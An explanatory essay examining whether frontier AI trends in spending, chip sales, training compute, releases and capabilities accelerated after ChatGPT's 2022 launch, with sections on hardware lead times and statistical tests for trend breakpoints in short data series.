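# Did frontier AI trend lines bend upward after the 2022 chatbot race began?

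## The claim, and what a bend would look like

Frontier AI models are those at or near the record for size or performance when their developers release them. Researchers chart the money companies spend on data centres, the computing power of the chips in them, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model (its training compute), and the scores finished models reach on tests. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold in a typical year since 2010, and steady growth of this kind forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale.

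OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rivals responded quickly and publicly, and the chatbot race is the open commercial competition that followed. Many people believe the race made frontier AI advance faster than it otherwise would have. If they are right, at least some of the charted lines should climb more steeply after late 2022. A bend is a lasting change in the slope of a trend line, and its breakpoint is the date at which the fitted line changes.

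### The events of the race

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview, and it had a million users within five days (Quartz, 2025). In December 2022 Google's management declared an internal "code red", Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times. On 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, which had also invested in 2019 and 2021. The usual figure for the deal is $10 billion, but Microsoft did not disclose the amount, according to DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. A day later Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine built with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023). The Chinese technology company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, according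 to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted by Tony (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4, a much larger model than its predecessors, on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. Anthropic, a younger company, introduced its assistant Claude the same day. Google's first Gemini model followed in December.

Nadella was talking about search, as he was that same week when he said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). The race began as a contest over products. A company that already has a model can release a chatbot built on it within weeks, but it cannot produce a model ten times larger that quickly. The race could therefore affect release dates well before it affected training compute.

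The competition also lasted. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own over Google's Gemini 3 and postponed other projects, including advertising, to concentrate on ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). That matters because a single scare in the winter of 2022 might explain a jump in spending, but would hardly explain a growth rate that stays higher for years.

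### Exponential growth on a log scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by about the same number, called its growth factor, every year. With a growth factor of 5x, next year's value is five times this year's. Exponential growth is hard to show on an ordinary chart. One of the largest AI models of 2020 used 600,000 times more computing power than the 2012 model that first made deep learning popular, according to *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If the 2012 model's bar were one centimetre high, the 2020 model's would be six kilometres high.

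A log scale solves this by showing equal ratios as equal vertical distances. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and each tenfold step is one order of magnitude. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a larger growth factor makes the line steeper. If the growth factor rises permanently, the line bends upward.

Analysts report the same slope in several units. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so this is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so compute doubles every 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The same conversion can be used to check other figures. Epoch AI puts total growth among the five largest models at roughly 10,000-fold since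 2020, or four orders of magnitude, which takes a little under six years at 0.7 a year.

Differences in growth rate are hard to see on a logarithmic chart. Growth of 4x a year rises 0.60 orders of magnitude annually and growth of 5x rises 0.70, so the two lines look nearly parallel. After three years, though, the faster one has grown 125x and the slower one 64x, almost a twofold difference.

Some measures don't need a log scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The index rises by a roughly constant number of points each year, currently about 14, so it forms a straight line on an ordinary axis. A bend in that line would be a change in the number of points gained per year.

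### Four possible findings

Suppose a quantity grew 4x a year until the end of 2022, when it reached 1. The invented figures below show what could have happened next.

| End of year | No change | Level shift: a 3x jump in 2023, then the old rate | Bend: 6x a year from 2023 | Line the race paid for | That last line without the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
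| 2024 | 16 | 48 | 36 | 16 | 4 |
| 2025 | 64 | 192 | 216 | 64 | 8 |
| 2026 | 256 | 768 | 1,296 | 256 | 16 |

If nothing changed, the points after 2022 fall on the line extended from the earlier data. In a level shift, the line jumps and then continues parallel to its old course. In a bend, the new line starts where the old one ended, and the gap between them grows gradually. In the example, the gap reaches a factor of 1.5 in the first year and about 5 by the fourth.

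Level shifts and bends are easy to confuse while a series is short. In the table, the level shift is still ahead of the bend at the end of 2024 but behind it a year later, and the two cross after about 2.7 years. An analyst who compared only 2022 with autumn 2025 would therefore find the same total growth in both columns. To tell them apart, the analyst would have to look at the path in between, which scatter among individual models can obscure. The difference matters because a level shift moves progress ahead of the old trend only once, while a bend moves it further ahead every year.

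A level shift can also be measured in time. If the race brought every frontier model forward by three months and did nothing else, then at 5x growth a year the whole line would move up by a factor of about 1.5 and continue at its old slope. The race would have sped up AI by three months without bending the trend line.

A trend line could have kept its slope only because the race brought in more money. On a chart, this would look the same as the race having no effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Lohn and Musser give a reason to take the possibility seriously. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, they warned that the growth of AI's computing demand "cannot be sustained for long". Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5x a year, and that the computing power a dollar of chip spending buys has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together,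 these give 5.2x a year, close to the 5x growth in training compute, although the figures do not cover quite the same years. The trend therefore depended on rising budgets. If budgets had stayed flat, better chips alone would have doubled training compute every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

It is unclear whether such a funder would have appeared without a race. Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, so large sums were already going into AI before any chatbot was famous. An undated warning that growth must eventually slow also does not show that it would have slowed in 2023. Better evidence would be a spending line that bends upward while the compute line stays straight, or forecasts made before ChatGPT that compute would flatten.

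### The two positions

People who think the race sped up frontier AI point first to what companies did. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design that underlies every modern large language model, and the company had chatbots in development but kept them from the public. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in September 2025 that Google had not got its chatbot to a level people would have accepted, and Goldman quotes him as saying that it would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line". After ChatGPT, companies could see what they could lose by waiting. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter also grew roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI places this surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a new Nvidia chip, the H100, led it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that models later improved faster too, with the best score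 on its capabilities index growing about 90% faster from April 2024 than before.

This is a respectable case, but each part of it has a weakness. Pichai's "few months" is a chief executive's guess about his own company, and even if it is right, it describes a level shift in release dates rather than a bend. Growth in chip sales fell back to about 2.5x a year from 2024. One steep year followed by slower ones looks more like a level shift spread over four quarters than a bend, though that depends on how fast sales grew before 2023. The acceleration in capabilities does look like a bend, but it came about sixteen months after ChatGPT and, by Epoch AI's account, at about the time that reasoning models arrived. Companies use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long working before they answer, and the race may or may not have contributed to that change of method. Epoch AI's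 *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. However, the trend it uses for comparison begins in 2023, so it compares later years of the race with earlier ones and has no baseline from before the race.

The opposing view is that the curves were already exponential and simply carried on. TIME gave a popular version of it in 2023: capabilities follow predictably from compute, data and algorithms, three inputs that have been improving for decades. The fullest statistical version is Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024. It starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3×10²³ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and projects forward at 4x and at 5x a year:

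| Model and release | Projected at 4x a year | Projected at 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ |

Both models fall between the two projections, and Epoch AI concludes that the trend "has held". On this view, progress had been under way for years before the public noticed it in November 2022. Most people learned from ChatGPT that language models could do more than they had thought, and without it they would have learned this from GPT-4 a few months later.

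The fit is impressive, but it is limited evidence about the race. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, too soon for anyone to have planned, trained and tested a model of that size in response. It shows that the line was straight until the race began, and Gemini Ultra is the only one of these models that can show what happened afterwards. For the wider group of notable models, Epoch AI measured growth of 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, almost exactly the long-run rate, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval includes both a severe slowdown and a doubling of the growth factor, so Epoch AI says that it cannot rule out an acceleration.

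The two camps are often talking about different trend lines. Training compute could keep growing at its old rate while releases come faster and chip spending jumps. To be useful, the question has to specify a quantity and a date, and the answer may differ from one quantity to the next.

### From money to capabilities

The trend lines have an order because each quantity depends on the one before it. Money buys chips and the data centres that house them, and the chips make training runs possible. Training runs produce models, which companies release and researchers test for capabilities. Microsoft's January 2023 deal with OpenAI illustrates the first steps, since Microsoft both invested in the company and promised to spend more on the supercomputers OpenAI uses to train its models.

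An impulse that enters at the money end can weaken, or change shape, at every link:

- A dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell, took over most of the spending. A jump in computing power can thus come from a supplier's product cycle.
- Chips do not all go into training. Many of them serve the finished models to users, and a popular chatbot needs a great many. Total chip power could surge for this reason while the largest training runs grow at their old pace.
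- A company decides when a model goes out. Google held its chatbots back in 2022, so release dates can move although nothing has changed in the training of models.
- Better methods and better data enter from the side. They let a given amount of compute produce a stronger model, and capabilities can bend upward because of them with no bend in spending at all.

The chain also takes time. Gigawatt-scale data centres, which each use roughly as much electricity as a million American homes, take about two years to build. A bend that began with money in 2023 should therefore appear first in spending and last in the capabilities of finished models. If capabilities bent before training compute did, money from the race is a poor explanation for that bend.

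Better models can also lead to more spending, because they bring in users, revenue and investors. Goldman reported that in late 2025 OpenAI was counting on another $100 billion of outside capital and on growing subscription income. A chart on which spending and model capability rise together therefore cannot show how much each contributed to the other.

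## How long a decision takes to reach a finished model

We can find the earliest date the race could show up in each trend line by adding up the delays between a company's decision to spend more and the release of a new model. Developers publish few of these delays, so several of the figures below come from a single model or building site.

### Getting the hardware

Companies can decide quickly. Microsoft and OpenAI announced their deal 54 days after the release of ChatGPT, although they may have been negotiating before then. Google's management reacted within a month. A fair guess is therefore that a company that took ChatGPT seriously needed two months to change its plans.

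The next delay depends on how much hardware the company wants. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*:

| Investment in computing | Main obstacle | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips from a cloud provider | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
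| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Rented chips are enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A newcomer could join the race within weeks, but only with a model well short of the frontier. The six months needed for purchased chips match Meta's wait when it added 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, to a research cluster. Analysts also reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which it calls its best guess, is that every tenfold increase in computing adds a year of delay.

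Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to date the construction of the largest data centers. It measures the time from the first visible land clearing or building work until the site reaches one gigawatt. This typically takes two years, but the sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* range from 1 to 3.6 years. The delay from the decision itself is longer because these figures exclude the time a company spends finding land and arranging power before construction begins.

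After construction, engineers install the chips, connect them and get them working together on one job, a stage called bring-up. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working building, and allows longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. Companies can order chips while the building goes up, so the wait for chips overlaps with construction, and whichever takes longer sets the date.

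### Training and testing

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier training runs have been getting 1.4x longer each year and would last a year by around 2029. At that rate, a typical run would have taken about three months in 2025.

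Epoch AI thinks training runs much longer than a year are unlikely, and notes that competition between products may shorten them. A race could therefore lower training compute, since a company in a hurry may stop a run early and get less computation from the same chips. In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg described such a choice at Meta in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*). He said one of Meta's Llama 3 models was still improving when its training ended, but Meta had to weigh training it further against starting work on Llama 4.

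In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples and human ratings to make it more useful and safer. Testing overlaps with this stage, and the two together took about seven months for GPT-4 and about six weeks for xAI's Grok 3. Competing companies can save time most easily here because they can shorten these stages without buying anything.

### Decisions that came before the race

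OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. An unofficial profile on the website LifeArchitect, *GPT-4*, puts the start of training in May 2022. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, also titled *GPT-4*, the company had spent the previous two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which dates the start of that work to early 2021.

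Some of GPT-4's post-training must have come after the model "finished training", because OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to make it less prone to inventing facts. OpenAI was also still testing the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. ChatGPT therefore affected GPT-4, but only at the end of its development. OpenAI reported that post-training with human feedback did not improve the model's exam results, so the abilities that impressed people in March 2023 came mainly from training that had ended the previous summer.

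The release date was a separate decision. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because it worried about setting off a race. It also hired forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI launched in March anyway. Competition may have brought the release forward by weeks or months, but it cannot have made the model larger.

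Meta also placed an important chip order before the race. When Patel suggested that the company had started acquiring H100s in 2022, Zuckerberg did not dispute the date. He said Meta had run short of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, while trying to catch up with TikTok in recommending short videos. He ordered enough for that job and then doubled the order in case something else came along. He expected the extra chips to be used for training large models, probably for recommending content. Chips ordered because of the rivalry with TikTok thus helped Meta enter the chatbot race. If many of them arrived in 2023, they would count towards that year's surge in chip sales even though ChatGPT had nothing to do with the order.

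### Decisions made during the race

Google's Gemini Ultra, unlike GPT-4, came late enough to be a response to ChatGPT. Google previewed Gemini in May 2023 and announced it on 6 December, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 1.0 with Nano, Pro, and Ultra sizes* (2023). The announcement came a year and six days after ChatGPT's release. On 3 November, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the model was still in "sort of training or fine-tuning", in an interview quoted in LifeArchitect's timeline *Google DeepMind Gemini*.

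Google could move this fast because it designs its own AI chips. It trained Gemini on two generations of them (*Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model*, 2023), so it did not have to wait for Nvidia's. A data centre that Google approved in January 2023 would normally have opened in 2024 at the earliest. Gemini Ultra can therefore show whether the race led Google to put more of its existing or planned chips into one model, but it came too early to show the effect of data centres approved after the race began.

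xAI's Colossus computing cluster in Memphis is the fast case. Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, and the company first tried to use Oracle's cloud to train Grok 3 before deciding to buy its own hardware. It heard that a cluster of this size would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, but it finished in 122 days. It saved time by putting the 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former Electrolux factory (Deseret News, 2025). Training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived (NVIDIA, 2024).

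Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus came online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. The work had taken 122 days, so it began in early May. xAI finished pre-training in early January 2025, according to Junge's notes on the launch event, *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, and released Grok 3 on 17 February, nine and a half months after work on Colossus began. Grok 3 still came out 26 months after ChatGPT, because xAI didn't exist until 2023 and didn't start on Colossus until 2024.

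OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3 and, as Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, two years after GPT-4. The team said in a company video that it had begun the project about two years earlier, knowing that a large new cluster was coming. It prepared for about a year before starting the training run, according to Deciphr AI's automatically generated notes on the video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Hardware only partly explains the wait, as OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology that the company had also been focusing on reasoning models.

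### When the race could show

Suppose a company decided at the end of January 2023 to train a larger model. If pre-training took three months, and post-training and testing took between six weeks and seven months, the release would fall in one of these periods:

- With chips the company already had, between mid-June and the end of November 2023.
- With newly bought chips, between mid-December 2023 and the end of May 2024.
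- With a new data centre that took one to two years to build, between mid-June 2024 and the end of November 2025.

Epoch AI fits its training-compute trend to publication dates, so it dates GPT-4 to March 2023, although OpenAI had finished the model's main training run by August 2022.

A gigawatt-scale data centre would take even longer. If construction had begun in January 2023 and taken the typical two years, the first models trained there would have come out in the second half of 2025. Developers evidently started later, since Epoch AI still described the largest data centres in 2026 as approaching a gigawatt. The race's biggest construction projects have therefore barely begun to affect finished models.

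Better training methods don't require a new building, but they also take time to develop. Chen described reasoning models as a discovery of the previous one and a half to two years. Counting back from the release of GPT-4.5, that work began between February and August 2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, 13 to 19 months later. Companies can't plan when they will make a discovery, and this is only one example from one company.

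The table below gives the expected window for each series, assuming that companies made their decisions early in 2023. If they decided later, every date would move later too.

| Series | First possible sign | Main window | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 to 2025 | Budgets can change within months, but construction spreads payments over years |
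| Chip sales | Mid-2023 | Mid-2023 to the end of 2024, with a possible second rise from 2025 | Chips take about six months to arrive, and upgrading a chip factory takes two years |
| Training compute | Mid-2023, using existing chips | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | The largest runs need new data centres |
| Releases | December 2022 | 2023 onwards | Companies can release finished models at once |
| Capabilities | Early 2023, if finished models come out sooner | Mid-2024 to late 2025 for gains from compute; uncertain for better methods | More compute reaches users only in finished models, and research has no fixed schedule |

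November 2022 is therefore a sensible breakpoint only for releases. Using it for other trends mixes models and chips from before the race with those the race produced, which can hide a real bend. Suppose training compute grew 4x a year until mid-2024 and 6x a year afterwards. Measured from the release of ChatGPT to the end of 2025, growth would average about 4.9x a year, because half of that period came before the change. The wrong breakpoint can also exaggerate the race's effect. GPT-4 would count as a product of the race, and so would any chips that Meta had ordered to compete with TikTok.

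A flexible delay can explain almost any result. If training compute stays on its old line through 2024, supporters of the race hypothesis can say that the data centres aren't ready yet. If capabilities bend in April 2024, they can say that the delay was sixteen months. Someone who accepts any delay of up to three years will count every bend between December 2022 and late 2025 as support. In a series from 2020 to 2026, a randomly timed bend unrelated to the race would fall in that period about 43% of the time. The window for training compute in the table is about a year and a half long, which cuts the chance of a false match to about 21%.

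Analysts should decide which period they expect a bend in before they look at the data. Even then, a bend in that period might have another cause, such as a new generation of chips. A missing bend is also hard to interpret, because people who believe the race bent the trend can assume a later decision instead of a longer delay. If training compute shows no bend by the end of 2025, they can argue that the important decisions came in 2024, and xAI's schedule shows that at least one did. To test that argument, researchers would need to know when each company committed the money, but companies usually announce a data centre well after they have decided to build it.

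## How a bend is tested in a short series

To test for a bend, an analyst fits the same data twice, once with a single straight line and once with two line segments that meet at a breakpoint. The two segments always fit at least as well, because they form a single line when their slopes are equal. A better fit is therefore weak evidence of a bend unless the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Many frontier series contain only 15 or 20 models, and with so few, chance can produce a large improvement.

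### The hinge equation

The usual model is a hinge regression:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity, or the score itself for an index that rises in a straight line, and t is time in years. The line has height a at time zero and slope b before the breakpoint τ. The last term is zero until τ and then changes by c each year, so the later slope is b + c. If there was no bend, c is zero. If training compute grew 4x a year before the breakpoint and 6x a year after it, b would be 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and c would be 0.18.

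Researchers in other fields use the same equation. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) applies it to the concentration of a gas, and *Trends in upper respiratory infection burden among children and adolescents* applies it to the logarithm of infection rates.

The two segments of a hinge meet at τ, so a hinge cannot represent a jump in level. To allow for one, an analyst adds a constant, d, to the fitted values at all dates after τ. Without d, a jump in the data distorts the fitted slopes. Epoch AI fitted the model to training compute both with and without d.

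### Choosing the breakpoint

If the analyst knows τ, ordinary least squares finds a, b and c in one step by minimising the residual sum of squares, the total of the squared vertical distances between the data and the line. If τ is unknown, the analyst repeats the calculation for many candidate dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum. Casini and Perron (2018) describe this as the standard method in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for its capabilities index.

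Analysts don't look for a break near either end of the series, since almost any slope will fit two or three models. Epoch AI searched from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the dates. In *Structural Breaks* (2012), the econometrician Bruce Hansen recommends searching only the middle 70% of the sample. For training compute, Epoch AI also required at least ten models on each side of the breakpoint. In a series of twenty models, that rule would leave only one place to put the break. With these limits, analysts can't find a recent bend until enough models have followed it.

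The best-fitting date for a break may fit only slightly better than nearby dates. Hansen looked for a break in the behaviour of US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The best date was the end of 1980, but many others fitted nearly as well. One method gave a 90% confidence interval of three years, and another gave an interval of thirty years. Casini and Perron report that the more common type of interval is too narrow when a break is small. A precise breakpoint therefore calls for caution. For example, Epoch AI dates the bend in its index to 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval 17 months wide.

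### Penalties for extra parameters

The straight line has two fitted parameters, a and b, while the hinge with an unknown date has four. Two common scores charge for the difference. For a least-squares fit to n models with k parameters and a residual sum of squares RSS, they are:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are each the sum of two terms, and the statistical model with the lower total is preferred. The first term is the same in both and falls as the fit improves. The second is a penalty for the number of parameters. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, while BIC adds the natural logarithm of n, the number of AI models in the series, which exceeds 2 when n is eight or more.

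With twenty models, the AIC penalty is 4 points larger for the hinge than for the straight line, so the hinge must reduce the residual sum of squares by about 18% to get the better score. The BIC penalty is about 6 points larger, which raises the required reduction to about 26%.

Even that may be too lenient. The US National Cancer Institute develops software that finds bends in disease rates, and its *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)* describes a variant of BIC, called BIC3, with a harsher penalty. BIC3 counts three parameters for every bend, where ordinary BIC counts two. A hinge fitted to twenty models would then need a 36% cut. According to the institute, ordinary BIC works better when the change in slope is small, but an analyst with real data doesn't know how large the change is.

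A lower score also shows only that the hinge is the better of the two models compared. If growth had been speeding up gradually for years, a hinge would usually still fit better than a straight line, but its breakpoint would mark a date on which nothing in particular happened. Epoch AI acknowledged that its first analysis of the index did not include a smoothly accelerating curve. Its follow-up, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, compared eight shapes and found that several accelerating ones fitted well.

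### A fixed date and a searched date

If an analyst chooses the breakpoint before looking at the data, the standard tool is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares the fit with and without a change at the breakpoint, and ordinary statistical tables show how much improvement to expect from chance alone.

Those tables are designed for a single test, so they no longer apply once the analyst has searched for the date. Even if the true line is perfectly straight, the models scatter around it, and somewhere in the series a few low ones will happen to come before a few high ones. A search tests many dates and selects the one where this scatter looks most like a bend.

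The problem remains even if the search for a date was informal. Hansen (1992) cites the 1974 oil shock, which economists "know" slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards. He argues that a conventional test at 1974 is impossible because economists had already taken the date from the data. The same objection applies to anyone who sees a capabilities chart steepen in 2024, looks for an event nearby and then tests that date. For the series on releases, ChatGPT's launch is a better candidate for a fixed date, because people chose it for its effect on the industry, before most of the later data existed.

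In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed testing every possible break date and keeping the largest statistic, but economists had no tables of critical values for it until Andrews (1993) published them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. Andrews explained that the usual theory fails because, if there is no break, there is no breakpoint τ to estimate. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to several breaks at unknown dates and to determining how many there are.

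A corrigendum under the same title, Andrews (2003), gives more accurate thresholds. When one coefficient may change, chance pushes the statistic above these values 5% of the time:

| Dates searched | 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| One fixed date, at the midpoint | 3.79 |
| The middle 10% of the series | 5.65 |
| The middle 70% of the series | 8.68 |

A test statistic of 6 would be significant if the date were fixed in advance, but would fall well short after a wide search. It would also be significant if the analyst had limited the search in advance to the middle tenth of the series. This is the statistical reason for choosing a window beforehand, even when nobody can name the exact date.

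Andrews's figures do not apply exactly to trend lines because time is a trending variable, which Hansen notes needs a different theory. For a hinge in a long, evenly spaced series, an approximation by the statistician R. B. Davies gives a threshold of about 6.4 for a search over the middle 70% of the series. This is lower than Andrews's 8.68 because hinges at neighbouring dates have almost the same shape, so the search amounts to fewer separate attempts. It is still much higher than the fixed-date threshold. An analyst who searched for the date but used the fixed-date threshold would find a bend in nearly a fifth of perfectly straight trends.

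All these thresholds also assume a large sample, which a short series doesn't provide. In Hansen's growth example, the large-sample table gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a series with no break would produce a statistic that large less than 1% of the time. He then simulated series with no break, searched each one in the same way, and counted how often the statistic was as large as the one from the real data. The p-value rose to 0.106, and the apparent break was no longer significant. His data covered about 200 quarters, roughly ten times the number of models in a typical frontier series.

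This kind of simulation, called a bootstrap, works well for AI data as long as the simulated series are generated from a straight line. Epoch AI's bootstrap for its capabilities index instead resamples the real models and refits the hinge each time. This measures how much the bend depends on particular models, rather than how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance.

### How large a bend has to be

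Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real bend. Suppose developers release ten evenly spaced models in the three years before a known breakpoint and ten more in the three years after it. Suppose the models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, so that a typical model lies within a factor of two of the line.

The standard error of a slope is the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their average. With ten dates a third of a year apart, that sum is 9.17, so a scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude gives each slope a standard error of 0.3/√9.17, or about 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. Both slopes are uncertain, so the difference between them has a larger standard error, √2 × 0.10 = 0.14. To pass a 5% test, the measured change must be about 1.96 times that, or 0.27 orders of magnitude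 a year.

| Growth before and after | True change in slope | Approximate chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4x, then 6x a year | 0.18 | 24% |
| 4x, then 7.5x a year | 0.27 | 50% |
| 4x, then 10x a year | 0.40 | 80% |

An increase from 4x to 6x a year would be very large in practice, but the analyst would miss it about three times out of four. An increase to 7.5x would be barely detectable. If the analyst also had to search for the date of the bend, that threshold would rise to about 9x.

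In a series this short, "no significant bend" is therefore weak evidence that growth did not change. Even if the analyst measured exactly the same growth before and after, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a halving of the growth factor to an increase of almost 90%.

Lengthening the series helps much more than adding models. With releases at the same rate but six years on each side, the chance of detecting an increase from 4x to 6x rises to about 95%. Reaching 80% within the original six-year span would take nearly 60 models on each side instead of ten. These figures also assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. Successive models from one company often share hardware and methods, so the data probably contain less information than the figures assume.

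### Which models count as the frontier

Before fitting a trend, the analyst has to decide which models to include. One option is a running record, which includes a model only if it beats every earlier one. Another is a running top ten, which includes every model that was among the ten largest when it came out. Epoch AI used a running record for its capabilities index, which reduced 149 models to 17. For training compute, it now uses the top ten, but in 2022 it used models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window.

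On the same compute data, from 2010 to May 2024, the older rule gives growth of 3.7x a year and the top-ten rule gives 5.3x. The gap is 0.16 orders of magnitude a year, almost as large as the bend in the power example. Anyone comparing an estimate under the old rule with a later one under the new rule could mistake the change of definition for an acceleration. The size of the top group matters much less. The estimate stayed between about 5.2x and 5.4x for any size from five to twenty.

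A running record is especially sensitive to outliers because one exceptionally large model can keep every later model out of the series for years. In a top ten, that model takes up only one place, but outliers can still change the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that recent frontier compute grew 3.3x a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 4.2x a year without them. These two game-playing systems from DeepMind used most of their training compute to simulate games, and Epoch AI excluded them because they were trained so differently from other models. That is a better reason than their distance from the trend line, since an analyst who removes points because they fit badly can produce almost any result.

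The start date can also create or hide a bend. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but the early models were small compared with the largest AI systems and had room to catch up. Language models caught up in about 2020, and growth among the largest then slowed to around 5x a year. If the catch-up years are the baseline, growth after 2022 would have to be exceptionally fast to show any acceleration. Starting in 2021 avoids this problem but leaves fewer than two years of data from before the race.

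### More entrants raise the record

The number of developers can change the frontier even if no developer improves faster. Suppose that in a given year every company draws its model's score at random from the same normal distribution. The average model is the same however many companies take part, but the best one tends to be higher when there are more draws. With a scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the expected results are:

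| Number of models | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Best model compared with an average one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2x |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9x |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.6x |
| 40 | 2.16 | 4.4x |

Increasing the number of models from five to twenty raises the expected record by 0.7 standard deviations, or a factor of about 1.6, even if methods do not improve. This is a level shift if the number then stays at twenty, but if it keeps doubling every year, the record grows a little faster than the average model, which would look like a bend in a short series. For example, if the average model improved 4x a year, the record would grow about 5.2x in the year the number of models doubled from five to ten, and 5.0x in the year it doubled again.

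The effect would be smaller in practice, because developers buy similar chips and copy one another's methods, and most newcomers start well below the leaders. It still matters here because the race attracted new companies. More entrants may be one way the race raised the record, but that would not mean any one company was progressing faster.

Analysts can avoid the problem by following the same companies throughout, but each company releases few large models. When Epoch AI looked only at OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it estimated growth of 10.9x a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.0x to 62.6x.

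### Testing predictions and correcting for release frequency

Cross-validation tests a curve on data that the analyst did not use to fit it. A curve that follows the scatter too closely will fit the models it was based on well but predict others badly. In the ten-fold version, the analyst divides the models into ten groups, leaves out each group in turn and predicts it from the rest. For the training compute of Google DeepMind's models, Epoch AI found that a broken line had a better BIC score than a simple trend but did not predict better in ten-fold cross-validation, so Epoch kept the simple trend.

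Ten-fold cross-validation is a lenient test for a trend over time, because most of the omitted models fall between earlier and later ones used to fit the curve. Expanding-window cross-validation is closer to real forecasting. In its study of four capability measures, Epoch AI fitted each curve to at least the earliest four or five points, predicted the points that followed, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main measure.

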